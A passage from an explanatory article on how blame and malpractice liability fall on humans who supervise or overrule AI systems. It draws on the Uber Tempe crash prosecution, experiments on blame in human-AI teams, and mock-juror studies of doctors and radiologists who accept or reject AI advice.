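On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed the probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame and that a crash had been inevitable with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor, as quoted by LAist, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job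 only", which was to watch the road.

Some of Uber's failings, such as poor handling of a known hazard, resemble those for which the Paris appeal court later convicted Airbus and Air France. In Arizona, because of the settlement and Polk's decision, neither the family's claim nor the criminal case led to a ruling on Uber's part in the death.

### Was Vasquez in a moral crumple zone?

The case meets the first condition of the three-part test, at least in criminal law, because Vasquez was the only one prosecuted. It also comes close to meeting the third. Uber had chosen the braking delay, the number of people in the car and how often to check on them, yet it faced no criminal charge. It did pay a settlement, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state.

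Uber's changes after the crash show how much control it had. By December 2018 it had put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also removed the one-second delay and changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. In Uber's own simulation, a version of the software from September 2018 recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Some of these changes took engineering work, but putting a second person in each car only restored a practice Uber had dropped a few months before the crash.

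The second condition, that the person had little real power to prevent the harm, is much harder to meet. Vasquez could have put her phone away. She knew the rule against using it, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross mid-block. The pilots of Flight 447 and the operators at Three Mile Island were trying to solve a problem with misleading information, whereas Vasquez was streaming a television show and not looking at the road. Kroll and colleagues recommend that investigators generally assume operators acted in good faith and did their best with the information they had, but that assumption is hard to apply to her.

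Vasquez's defenders can reply that Uber gave her a task that people are known to do badly, as the NTSB acknowledged. Elish questioned whether the role of safety driver was appropriate at all. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from an Arizona law journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in that seat to respond instantly. It clearly wasn't reasonable to expect that of someone relying on the alarm, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and doing so would have given her at least two seconds to respond.

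Other trained drivers had made the same mistake as Vasquez. Uber checked on its drivers infrequently and still caught 18 of them using phones. This doesn't excuse Vasquez, but it means Uber had good reason to expect that some of its drivers would be looking at a phone when the software failed.

The Tempe crash therefore only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had real power to prevent the death and deserves some of the blame. The stronger complaint is that prosecutors charged only her. A driver who had kept her phone in her bag but let her mind wander after an hour of uneventful driving would fit the idea much better, and Uber's design would have left Herzberg just as dependent on that driver.

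### Does the public blame the human?

Police and prosecutors in Arizona focused on the person at the wheel. Experiments suggest that the public often does the same, though not always. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car, and asked people to divide the blame. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would underreact to faulty software and that juries would therefore be a poor way to set safety standards for these cars.

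Niek Beckers and colleagues found something closer to a moral crumple zone in their 2022 paper, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. Participants recognized that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash but still put most of the blame on the driver.

Other experiments point the other way. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Peng Liu and Yong Du asked people to judge equivalent crashes of a partly automated car, caused by either the human or the automation. People judged the crash more harshly when the automation caused it, and assigned more blame to the automation and its creators. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Till Feier and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that people who delegated a decision that harmed others escaped punishment more easily if they had delegated it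 to a machine than to another person.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied responsibility at a bank rather than in cars. Across four experiments, about 1,800 native English speakers recruited online read about a two-member team that had made a mistake with loan applications. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers assigned more to the human (or, in the all-human team, to one particular human). In some versions they imagined being that person, and in others they judged a stranger.

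| Experiment | Participants | Whom they judged | Mistake | Human's score with AI partner | Human's score with human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Self | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (serious harm) | 602 in total | Stranger | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 (minor harm) | | Stranger | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
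| 3 | 296 | Self | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (stranger) | 601 in total | Stranger | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| 4 (self) | | Self | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Having an AI partner raised the human's score in every comparison, by 7 to about 13 points. The result held when participants judged themselves, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame to others.

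Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to perceived autonomy. When the partner was an AI, participants in the second experiment saw the human as having more freedom to decide, and this accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. In the other experiments, the researchers found no support for two rival explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth or that people see AI as lacking a mind.

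These shifts are moderate, and in the first experiment participants with an AI partner still put slightly more responsibility on the AI than on themselves. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance. Participants could choose only between the human and the AI, so the studies did not measure how much responsibility they would have given to the bank or the company that built the system.

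### How the person in the loop feels

The person supervising a machine may judge responsibility differently from an observer. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who each watched ten videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Each time the drone got into trouble, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it classified as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one. In the last round, every option led to a crash so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were on seven-point scales.

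People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so even a small choice seems to have been enough to make people feel responsible. The single-option group could have rejected the AI's choice but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. It was also the only group whose decisions were more accurate than those of people with six options.

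Participants did not hold the developer more responsible when they had less choice. Faas and colleagues state in their summary that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change either, but their analysis shows a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. If supervisors feel less responsible but ratings of the developer stay the same, a company could restrict its supervisors' choices without anyone feeling that the company had become more responsible. An outsider might still blame the supervisor, whose name is on the decision.

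### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Liu and Du told participants which party had caused the crash, and compared reactions to a machine's error with reactions to a human's. Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause unclear and compared a human who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. Both results could be true if people judge a known machine error more harshly than a human one, but suspect the human when they can't tell who made the mistake. Awad's results fit this reading fairly well, because participants blamed the party at fault when there was only one, and blamed the machine less when both were at fault.

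The response options also affect the results. On a single slider, any responsibility that participants don't assign to the AI goes to the human. Separate scales, like those in the drone study, let them hold everyone responsible at once. Including the machine's creators as an option probably also makes a difference, because many people find it more sensible to blame a company than software.

People may assign punishment differently from blame. The delegators in Feier's experiment had handed the decision over, whereas a safety driver is supposed to stay in charge. The machine's involvement may therefore protect a supervisor less than it protects someone who has openly delegated to it.

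None of these experiments reproduces the evidence the Arizona prosecutors had, which was video of the driver looking away and records of the show she was streaming. Participants also judged blame in general, while those in mock-juror studies of doctors are asked to apply a legal standard of care.

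## A chemotherapy dose: following or rejecting nonstandard AI advice

The first mock-juror studies of doctors and AI grew out of a hypothetical case about the dose of a cancer drug. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, used it to work out when US malpractice law would hold a doctor liable for following or rejecting an AI system's advice. They concluded that the law gives doctors a reason to ignore nonstandard advice, which departs from accepted treatment. Other researchers later put the same case to members of the public in the United States and Germany and to German physicians. The respondents' answers only partly match that conclusion.

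### Eight possible outcomes

A doctor consults an AI system about how much bevacizumab to give a woman with ovarian cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021), the standard dose in this example is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, and the nonstandard dose is 75. The standard dose suits most patients, but some may need the higher one.

The AI can recommend either dose, its advice can be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it. In this simplified example, one of the two doses is right and the other injures the patient.

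| AI's advice | Right for this patient? | Doctor's decision | Dose given | Patient injured? | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Follows | Standard | No | No |
| Standard | Yes | Rejects | High | Yes | **Yes** |
| Standard | No | Follows | Standard | Yes | No |
| Standard | No | Rejects | High | No | No |
| Nonstandard | Yes | Follows | High | No | No |
| Nonstandard | Yes | Rejects | Standard | Yes | No |
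| Nonstandard | No | Follows | High | Yes | **Yes** |
| Nonstandard | No | Rejects | Standard | No | No |

The last column applies the rules of negligence. In four of the eight cases, including the one in which the doctor rejected standard advice and turned out to be right, there is no claim because the patient was not injured. In the other four, liability depends on whether the doctor met the standard of care. Since competent doctors would have given the standard dose, a doctor who gave it is protected even if it was wrong for this patient.

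That leaves two cases in which the doctor is liable. In both, the high dose injured the patient, after the doctor either rejected standard advice that was right or followed nonstandard advice that was wrong. In this analysis, the AI's advice does not itself change whether the doctor is liable. A doctor who injures a patient with the high dose is liable even if the AI recommended it, while giving the standard dose avoids liability even if the AI correctly warned against it.

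### Why confirmation is the safest use

When choosing a dose, the doctor doesn't know whether the AI is right. The standard dose can lead to four of the outcomes in the table, none of which involves liability. The high dose can lead to the other four, and the doctor is liable in two of them. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would therefore give the standard dose whatever the AI recommended.

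Such a doctor could still use the AI, but only to support a decision they would have made anyway. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the authors' conclusion that the legally safest use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes". This can still help patients a little, since the AI may find the standard treatment faster than the doctor would.

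But a better-than-human system would provide most of its benefit when it disagrees with the doctor. Suppose an AI recommends the high dose for 100 patients and is right about 80. If their doctors follow the advice, 20 patients are injured and all 20 may have a claim. If the doctors reject it, 80 patients are injured and none has a claim. Rejecting the advice is legally safer for the doctors but injures four times as many patients. Price and colleagues recognized this problem, and in the passage Ridley quotes they say doctors may reject good recommendations, "in some cases to patients' detriment".

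The law therefore encourages doctors to give the standard dose to avoid liability, even when they think the patient needs more. That can mean overriding an AI that recommends the high dose or following one that recommends the standard dose.

Doctors can also avoid the dilemma by not consulting the AI. Dai and Singh studied this possibility with a mathematical model of a doctor who weighs the patient's health against fees and possible liability. They modified the 2019 analysis by assuming that either side can use the AI's recommendation as evidence in court. Giving the high dose then carries more liability if the AI recommended the standard dose, and less if it recommended the high dose, than if the doctor had not consulted an AI.

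In their model, a doctor who is almost certain of the right dose uses the AI, collects the fee for using it and ignores the result. Its recommendation will probably match the doctor's choice, so the legal risk is small. When the doctor is less certain, the recommendation is more likely to contradict that choice, and ignoring it is then legally dangerous. The doctor may therefore avoid the AI in harder cases, where it could have helped most. Making the AI more accurate doesn't necessarily solve this, because ignoring a more accurate system increases the doctor's expected liability. These results come from equations rather than observations of doctors, but they show that liability can affect whether doctors seek advice as well as whether they follow it.

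### How AI could become part of the standard of care

The 2019 conclusion depends on what doctors customarily do, which can change. According to MedTech Dive, Price and colleagues thought that relying on an AI recommendation might first become a defense for doctors whose nonstandard treatment injured someone. Eventually, doctors might be liable for rejecting nonstandard AI advice that was correct.

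In their 2024 handbook chapter, the three authors applied these stages to a new example. A patient has chronic migraines, and an AI system built into the medical records recommends either "Oldrug", the accepted treatment, or "Newdrug", a cancer medicine that seems to reduce migraines dramatically but can have severe side effects. The same eight outcomes follow, and the doctor is liable in the same two.

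They considered the first change much more likely in the near future. Once enough competent doctors follow an AI's nonstandard recommendations, the "respectable minority" rule will protect them. But the same rule will delay the second change by continuing to protect doctors who keep to the older treatment. For a while, then, both following the AI and ignoring it could be defensible. The first doctors to follow nonstandard advice take a risk, because there are not yet enough of them to count as a respectable minority.

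If following AI does become part of the standard of care, courts will have to decide how much checking to expect from doctors. The authors doubt that the law would ever require blind obedience. In their example, an AI recommends a very high dose of thalidomide, a drug notorious for causing birth defects, for a pregnant patient with mild nausea, and a competent doctor would refuse. The doctor's duty is less clear when the advice is merely surprising and the system can't explain it. The authors suggest that the doctor might then have to check how the developer built and tested the system, since nobody can check its reasoning.

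Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued that if the law makes doctors defer to machines, doctors could gradually lose the skill to notice when the machines get worse. Dai and Singh's model also gives some reason for caution. It compares current law with a rule that makes doctors liable for any injury that follows from departing from the AI's advice. Under the second rule, doctors in the model were more willing to use AI for some patients but less willing for others, and neither rule was better overall.

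The law does not seem to have reached either stage. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

### Testing the example on potential jurors

The table describes how the law should work, but in the United States a jury may decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first experiment on how jurors might judge these cases. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 US adults, chosen to match the national population by age, race and sex.

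Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer story. In every version, the hospital routinely used an AI system that had all the necessary regulatory approvals. The system recommended either the standard 900 milligrams of a chemotherapy drug every three weeks or 4,500 milligrams. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision in similar circumstances. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

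The four versions correspond to the table's four rows in which the patient is injured. The AI's advice was therefore bad whenever the doctor accepted it and good whenever the doctor rejected it.

The researchers compared four models of how people might judge the doctor:

- **Follow AI.** People approve of doctors who accept the AI's advice and disapprove of those who reject it, whatever the dose.
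- **Follow standard care.** People care only whether the doctor gave the standard dose. This is the 2019 account of the law.
- **Follow both.** People give the doctor credit for each. Accepting standard advice gets the highest rating because it earns both kinds of credit, and rejecting it gets the lowest because it earns neither. When the advice is nonstandard, the doctor can earn only one kind, so both decisions fall in between.
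- **Discretion.** People defer to the doctor, and all four versions get similar ratings.

The researchers excluded 704 people, nearly all for failing comprehension questions about the story, which left 1,356 responses. The average ratings were in the order that "follow both" predicts: 5.77 for accepting standard advice, 5.09 for accepting nonstandard advice, 4.55 for rejecting nonstandard advice and 3.87 for rejecting standard advice.

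Most jurors seem to have weighed both the AI's advice and standard care. The same averages could have come from two groups, one that cared only about the AI and another that cared only about standard care, but ratings should then have split into two clusters when the AI recommended the high dose, and they didn't. In follow-up questions, 77 percent of participants rated both factors as at least moderately important.

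Participants' ratings conflicted with the 2019 analysis when the advice was nonstandard. Under that analysis, a doctor who rejects such advice and gives the standard dose is not liable, while one who accepts it and injures the patient is. Participants instead rated accepting the advice about half a point higher than rejecting it, though the effect size was small (0.31).

Losing a third of the sample could have distorted the results, especially since the losses seem to have been uneven. The final sample included 761 people who read that the doctor accepted the advice but only 595 who read that the doctor rejected it, perhaps because the rejection stories were harder to follow. The researchers got similar results when they included everyone, so this is a minor worry.

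### The replication in the United States and Germany

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants and published the results in September 2026. They also tested whether the pattern held in Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. After removing people who hadn't finished the survey or had failed attention checks, they were left with 1,202 of 2,291 US adults, 1,358 of 2,283 German adults and 248 of 387 German physicians.

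Participants imagined themselves as jurors, or as medical experts if they were physicians. The researchers told them that the treatment decision had caused the patient's decline, so they had to judge only whether the doctor had acted as other reasonably careful practitioners could have.

| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, replication | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
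| Accepted nonstandard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| *Average gain from following the AI* | *1.2* | *0.4* | *0.2* | *0.5* |
| *Average gain from giving the standard dose* | *0.7* | *0.3* | *0.3* | *0.2* |

The journal misprinted one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07 on a seven-point scale. The table gives it as 6.07, which fits all three published confidence intervals that involve it. The last two rows are calculated from the averages above them. The first of these compares the two versions in which the doctor accepted the advice with the two in which the doctor rejected it, and the second compares the two standard-dose versions with the two high-dose versions.

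The US ratings were in the same order as in 2020, and "follow both" again fits them best. Accepting standard advice scored significantly higher than each of the other three decisions, rejecting it scored lowest, and the two decisions about nonstandard advice did not differ significantly. Tacconelli and colleagues present this as evidence that the pattern is stable over time.

The ratings fell in the same order in the replication, but the differences were much smaller. Accepting standard advice scored 1.9 points higher than rejecting it in 2020, and 0.7 points higher in the replication. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that any legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the use of AI became more common. The replication does not support that prediction, although the studies' different samples and slightly different wording may explain some of the drop.

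The paper also concludes that "follow both" best describes the German physicians, but the evidence is weaker. The physicians rated accepting advice above rejecting it. However, the effect of giving the standard dose was too small to distinguish from chance, and they rated the doctor who accepted nonstandard advice as highly as the one who accepted standard advice. "Follow AI" describes those results at least as well. With only 248 physicians, the study may have been too small to detect an effect of standard care.

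German adults, by contrast, gave somewhat more weight to standard care than to the AI's advice. They were also the harshest judges overall. The German physicians were the most lenient, with ratings about two-thirds of a point higher than those of US adults across the four versions. Doctors may be more lenient toward colleagues, or may know better how often a sound decision turns out badly.

### Does malpractice law discourage following nonstandard advice?

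Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that US malpractice law does not discourage doctors from following nonstandard AI advice. Their data support the narrower claim that potential jurors don't seem to prefer a doctor who rejects such advice to one who accepts it.

That narrower claim is fairly well supported. In the US replication, accepting nonstandard advice scored 0.13 points higher than rejecting it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 points lower to 0.41 points higher. So if rejecting the advice does protect a doctor in jurors' eyes, the protection is probably very small. The confidence interval is better evidence for this than the researchers' description of the two ratings as statistically equivalent, because their test counted any difference below half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points here, as equivalent. That margin is wider than the 0.7-point gap between accepting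 and rejecting standard advice, which is one of the study's main findings.

US participants still rated accepting nonstandard advice 0.29 points below accepting standard advice. This difference could matter to a doctor deciding whether to consult the AI, since nonstandard advice leaves the doctor in a worse position than standard advice whatever he or she does next. It doesn't affect a doctor who has already received nonstandard advice and can only accept or reject it. As Tobia and colleagues acknowledge, neither experiment included a doctor who had no AI, so neither can show whether consulting one raises or lowers the risk of liability.

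It is also hard to predict a verdict from a rating. A juror has to decide whether the doctor breached the standard of care, and nobody knows what rating on a seven-point scale corresponds to a breach, so a difference of a few tenths of a point might change many verdicts or almost none. In the replication, the average rating for each of the four decisions was above the midpoint of 4, even for rejecting standard advice. Participants therefore leaned toward calling all four reasonable, although the law as Price and colleagues describe it would make the doctor liable in two of them.

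Participants also judged the case alone, after reading a short account of it. Real jurors would hear from medical experts on both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The patient's expert would presumably stress that the doctor had given five times the usual dose, while the doctor's expert could describe the AI's record. The experiments don't show which would persuade jurors more. The judge matters even more when the doctor rejects nonstandard advice, because a judge can end the case before a jury hears it if it is beyond dispute that the doctor gave the standard treatment.

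The story may have encouraged people to side with the AI. Whenever the doctor rejected the advice, the patient was harmed and the AI turned out to have been right. Participants may have been reacting to a doctor who ignored a correct warning, and might have judged the doctor just as harshly if it had come from a colleague. In *Irène Buvat and Ken Herrmann Talk with Alexander Stremitzer, Kevin Tobia*, an interview about the first experiment, Tobia said he and his coauthors were running another study to compare reliance on an AI with reliance on a human.

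The data are also older than the publication date suggests. *AI and Increased Medical Liability?* (Tacconelli, 2023) reported nearly all of the lay responses in September 2023, three years before the full paper appeared. Far more physicians use AI now than then, and people who have since encountered it as patients may judge it differently, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

### When a doctor should still reject the advice

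Ken Herrmann, a professor of nuclear medicine, concluded in the interview that "if you do not follow an AI, you are screwed!" Alexander Stremitzer, one of the researchers, replied that a doctor with strong reason to think the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because there is no liability without harm.

He points out that the risk of liability is the chance of harming the patient multiplied by the chance of being held liable if harm occurs. The experiments bear only on the second of these. Suppose the AI recommends the standard dose, but the doctor thinks that dose has a 40 percent chance of harming this patient, compared with 10 percent for the high dose. If harm occurs, the doctor has a 20 percent chance of being held liable after accepting the advice and a 50 percent chance after rejecting it. Accepting the advice then carries an 8 percent risk of liability and rejecting it carries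 5 percent, so the better treatment for the patient is also legally safer for the doctor.

Now suppose the doctor's doubts are milder, and the chances of harm are 20 percent for the standard dose and 15 percent for the high one. Accepting the advice carries a 4 percent risk of liability and rejecting it 7.5 percent. The doctor still thinks the high dose is better but has a legal reason not to give it. These numbers are invented, but they show that defensive compliance should be most common among doctors who think the AI is probably wrong but are not sure. Tacconelli and colleagues similarly advise that overruling standard advice requires a firm belief that another treatment would be significantly better.

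A written explanation might help such a doctor. Stremitzer recommended that doctors record when they disagree with the AI, mainly so that developers can see where this happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Neither experiment tested whether a recorded reason makes jurors more lenient, a question Tobia called interesting for a future study.

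The experiments also let participants rate only the doctor's decision, although the hospital had chosen the AI system and made it part of routine care, and a developer had built it. The results therefore can't show whether people would blame the doctor more than the hospital or the developer, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would predict. The doctor did have real control, since nothing forced him or her to accept the dose, but had no way of knowing whether a surprising recommendation was a mistake or the kind of advice that makes the system worth having.

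### What remains of the 2019 analysis

The experiments support two of the 2019 predictions. Giving the standard dose when the AI recommended it was the safest position among US and German adults, and as safe as any other among German physicians. Rejecting standard advice that turned out to be right got the lowest average rating in every sample. The experiments don't test the rule that a patient without an injury has no claim, because the patient was always harmed.

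The prediction that holds up least well is that giving the standard dose protects a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice. It still describes what a judge should do when the standard of care is clear. But the doctor can't count on that protection if the experts disagree about the standard and the case goes to a jury, or if the two sides settle based on a guess about what a jury would do. The legal argument for rejecting nonstandard advice to avoid liability is therefore weaker than it looked in 2019, though the argument for following standard advice for the same reason remains.

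In October 2025, Gerke still told Medical Economics that using AI as a confirmatory tool was the safest approach "for now". But she cited Tobia's experiment as a sign that AI might be closer to the standard of care than people think. Doctors who follow her advice will tend to reject nonstandard recommendations, whether or not jurors would punish them for accepting one.

Both experiments concern a choice between two doses, where the doctor can fall back on an accepted treatment. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a scan shows a bleed has no such standard answer. Bettelheim reported in November 2026 that researchers had found that doctors who disagree with AI face a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

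## A missed brain bleed: jurors and the radiologist who overruled the AI

The percentages in Bettelheim's November 2026 article match those from an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, so the finding was not new. The same team, led from Brown University, published a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, which Bettelheim mentions only at the end of the article.

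In the chemotherapy experiments, participants rated a doctor on a seven-point scale. Bernstein's team instead asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care owed to the patient, and counted a "no" as siding with the patient. A yes-or-no answer is closer to what a juror decides, though participants again judged the case alone.

### Five versions of the same mistake

In the 2025 experiment, 652 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer in a patient who later died. Each person read one of five versions of the case, which differed only in their information about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

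| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the bleed than when no AI was used, even though the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share was about six points lower than with no AI, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The cancer results followed the same pattern. Unless jurors heard about error rates, the AI's result could hurt the radiologist's defense but did not clearly help it.

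### AI error rates as evidence

In the table, the false discovery rate is the share of a tool's alarms that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "normal" results that are wrong.

Suppose a tool with a false discovery rate of 50 percent flags 100 brain scans, so that only 50 of the patients have a bleed. A radiologist who agreed with every flag would report 50 nonexistent bleeds, and some of those patients might then miss t-PA, a clot-dissolving stroke drug that doctors withhold when there is bleeding. A good radiologist therefore has to overrule about half of this tool's flags, and overruling one is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

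A patient's lawyer could use the same number. If half the flags are right, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again before giving a drug that would worsen it. No lawyer in the experiment made this argument.

Disclosing the false discovery rate cut the share siding with the brain-bleed patient from 72.9 to 48.8 percent, not significantly different from the share when no AI was used. Disclosing the false omission rate helped the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed. In the cancer case, the same disclosures shifted opinion by only about six and seven percentage points. With roughly 136 people in each group, differences that small could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that error rates help a defendant comes mainly from the brain-bleed case. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two conditions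 and their outcomes differed in severity.

Bernstein's explanation, in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the result for the false discovery rate better than the result for the false omission rate, because jurors who see a false omission rate of 1 percent learn that the AI is nearly always right when it finds nothing. Participants may instead have used the numbers sensibly. They may have reasoned that the bleed was probably hard to see if an AI that is seldom wrong when it calls a scan normal also missed it, and that a flag is weak evidence of an obvious bleed when half of the AI's flags are wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

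Lawyers would also argue over which number the jury should hear. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes a tool for finding blood clots in the lungs that detects 94 percent of clots and correctly clears 95 percent of patients without one. In a hospital where 3 percent of patients have a clot, 1,000 scans would include 30 with a clot, and the tool would flag about 28 of them. It would also flag about 49 of the 970 scans without a clot. The lawyers could truthfully describe this tool in different ways, the patient's as 95 percent accurate and the radiologist's as one whose alarms are false 63 percent of the time.

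The 50 percent in the experiment is realistic for brain bleeds in some hospitals but not all. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of alarms are false among unselected emergency patients. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, a study of 432 scans from one emergency department, 39 of 90 alarms were false (43 percent), and only one of the 342 "normal" results was wrong. But counts for three tools in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* give lower rates of false alarms, 19 to 26 percent. An alarm is more likely to be right when more of the patients are ill, and between a fifth and a half of the scans in that study showed a bleed, compared with 12 percent in the single-department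 study.

A radiologist who wants to use this defense therefore needs the figure for their own hospital. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies call it essential to test a tool on local data and recommend looking closely at how often its positive and negative results are right. An individual radiologist can rarely organize such a test. If the hospital never ran one, the radiologist has to defend the decision without the figure.

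### The false alarms that jurors never see

If the radiologist with the 100 flagged scans dismisses all 50 false alarms but misses one of the 50 real bleeds, the radiologist is right about 99 scans and the AI about 50. They disagree on 51 scans, and the radiologist is right about 50 of those. Nobody sues over a false alarm that a doctor correctly dismissed, so the only disagreement that reaches a jury is the one in which the AI was right.

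The AI's flag makes the radiologist look reckless because it was a specific warning that the radiologist rejected. This adds to hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. Every participant knew that the patient had a bleed, so hindsight may have inflated even the 56 percent in the group that read nothing about AI.

Some of the extra severity may be justified. A radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning has had a better chance to find it than one who had no warning, and a juror can reasonably expect more care. How much more depends on how often the warnings are right, which participants in the plain "AI flagged it" version didn't know. An error rate supplies part of that information, but it describes only the tool. Bernstein's team didn't test whether jurors would be more lenient if they also saw how often this radiologist had been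 right to overrule the AI.

### Reading the scan once or twice

The follow-up study used the same brain-bleed story but changed how the radiologist worked. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke, and doctors order a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

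In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the same radiologist read it first without AI, then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times, though in cancer screening "double reading" usually means that two radiologists read the same image. Before the story, participants learned that radiologists must use the "care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists" in the circumstances, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

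The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient after a single read, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) after a double read. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0002). One sentence in AJMC's article reverses the result, though the article gives the correct counts. Carey's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* describes the single reader as seeming to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but the radiologist rejected that finding in both versions.

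The single-read result is close to the 72.9 percent from 2025, which makes the original finding more credible. The double-read result is close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist with no AI, so a second read seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. However, that comparison uses two different groups of participants, and the follow-up had no version without AI.

The follow-up also changed two things at once, because the double reader looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants may have credited the extra effort or the independent judgment. The preprint acknowledges this when it says the penalty shrinks if the radiologist reads twice, "or at least" gives an interpretation before using AI. If the independent judgment earned the credit, a practice might get the same legal benefit by hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has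 recorded an answer.

### Will radiologists stop disagreeing with AI?

Baird thinks these results give radiologists a reason not to disagree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. He expects this to cause patients unnecessary tests and anxiety, a concern Bernstein has also raised. This would be defensive compliance, in which a radiologist who sees no bleed reports a possible one or orders another scan because the AI flagged one.

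The inference is plausible, but the experiments measured the opinions of mock jurors, not the behavior of radiologists. In both experiments, the radiologist had missed the injured patient's condition. Neither tested the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist accepts a false alarm from the AI and a stroke patient is left disabled because doctors withheld the t-PA. If jurors punished that mistake just as harshly, agreeing with the AI would give the radiologist no legal advantage.

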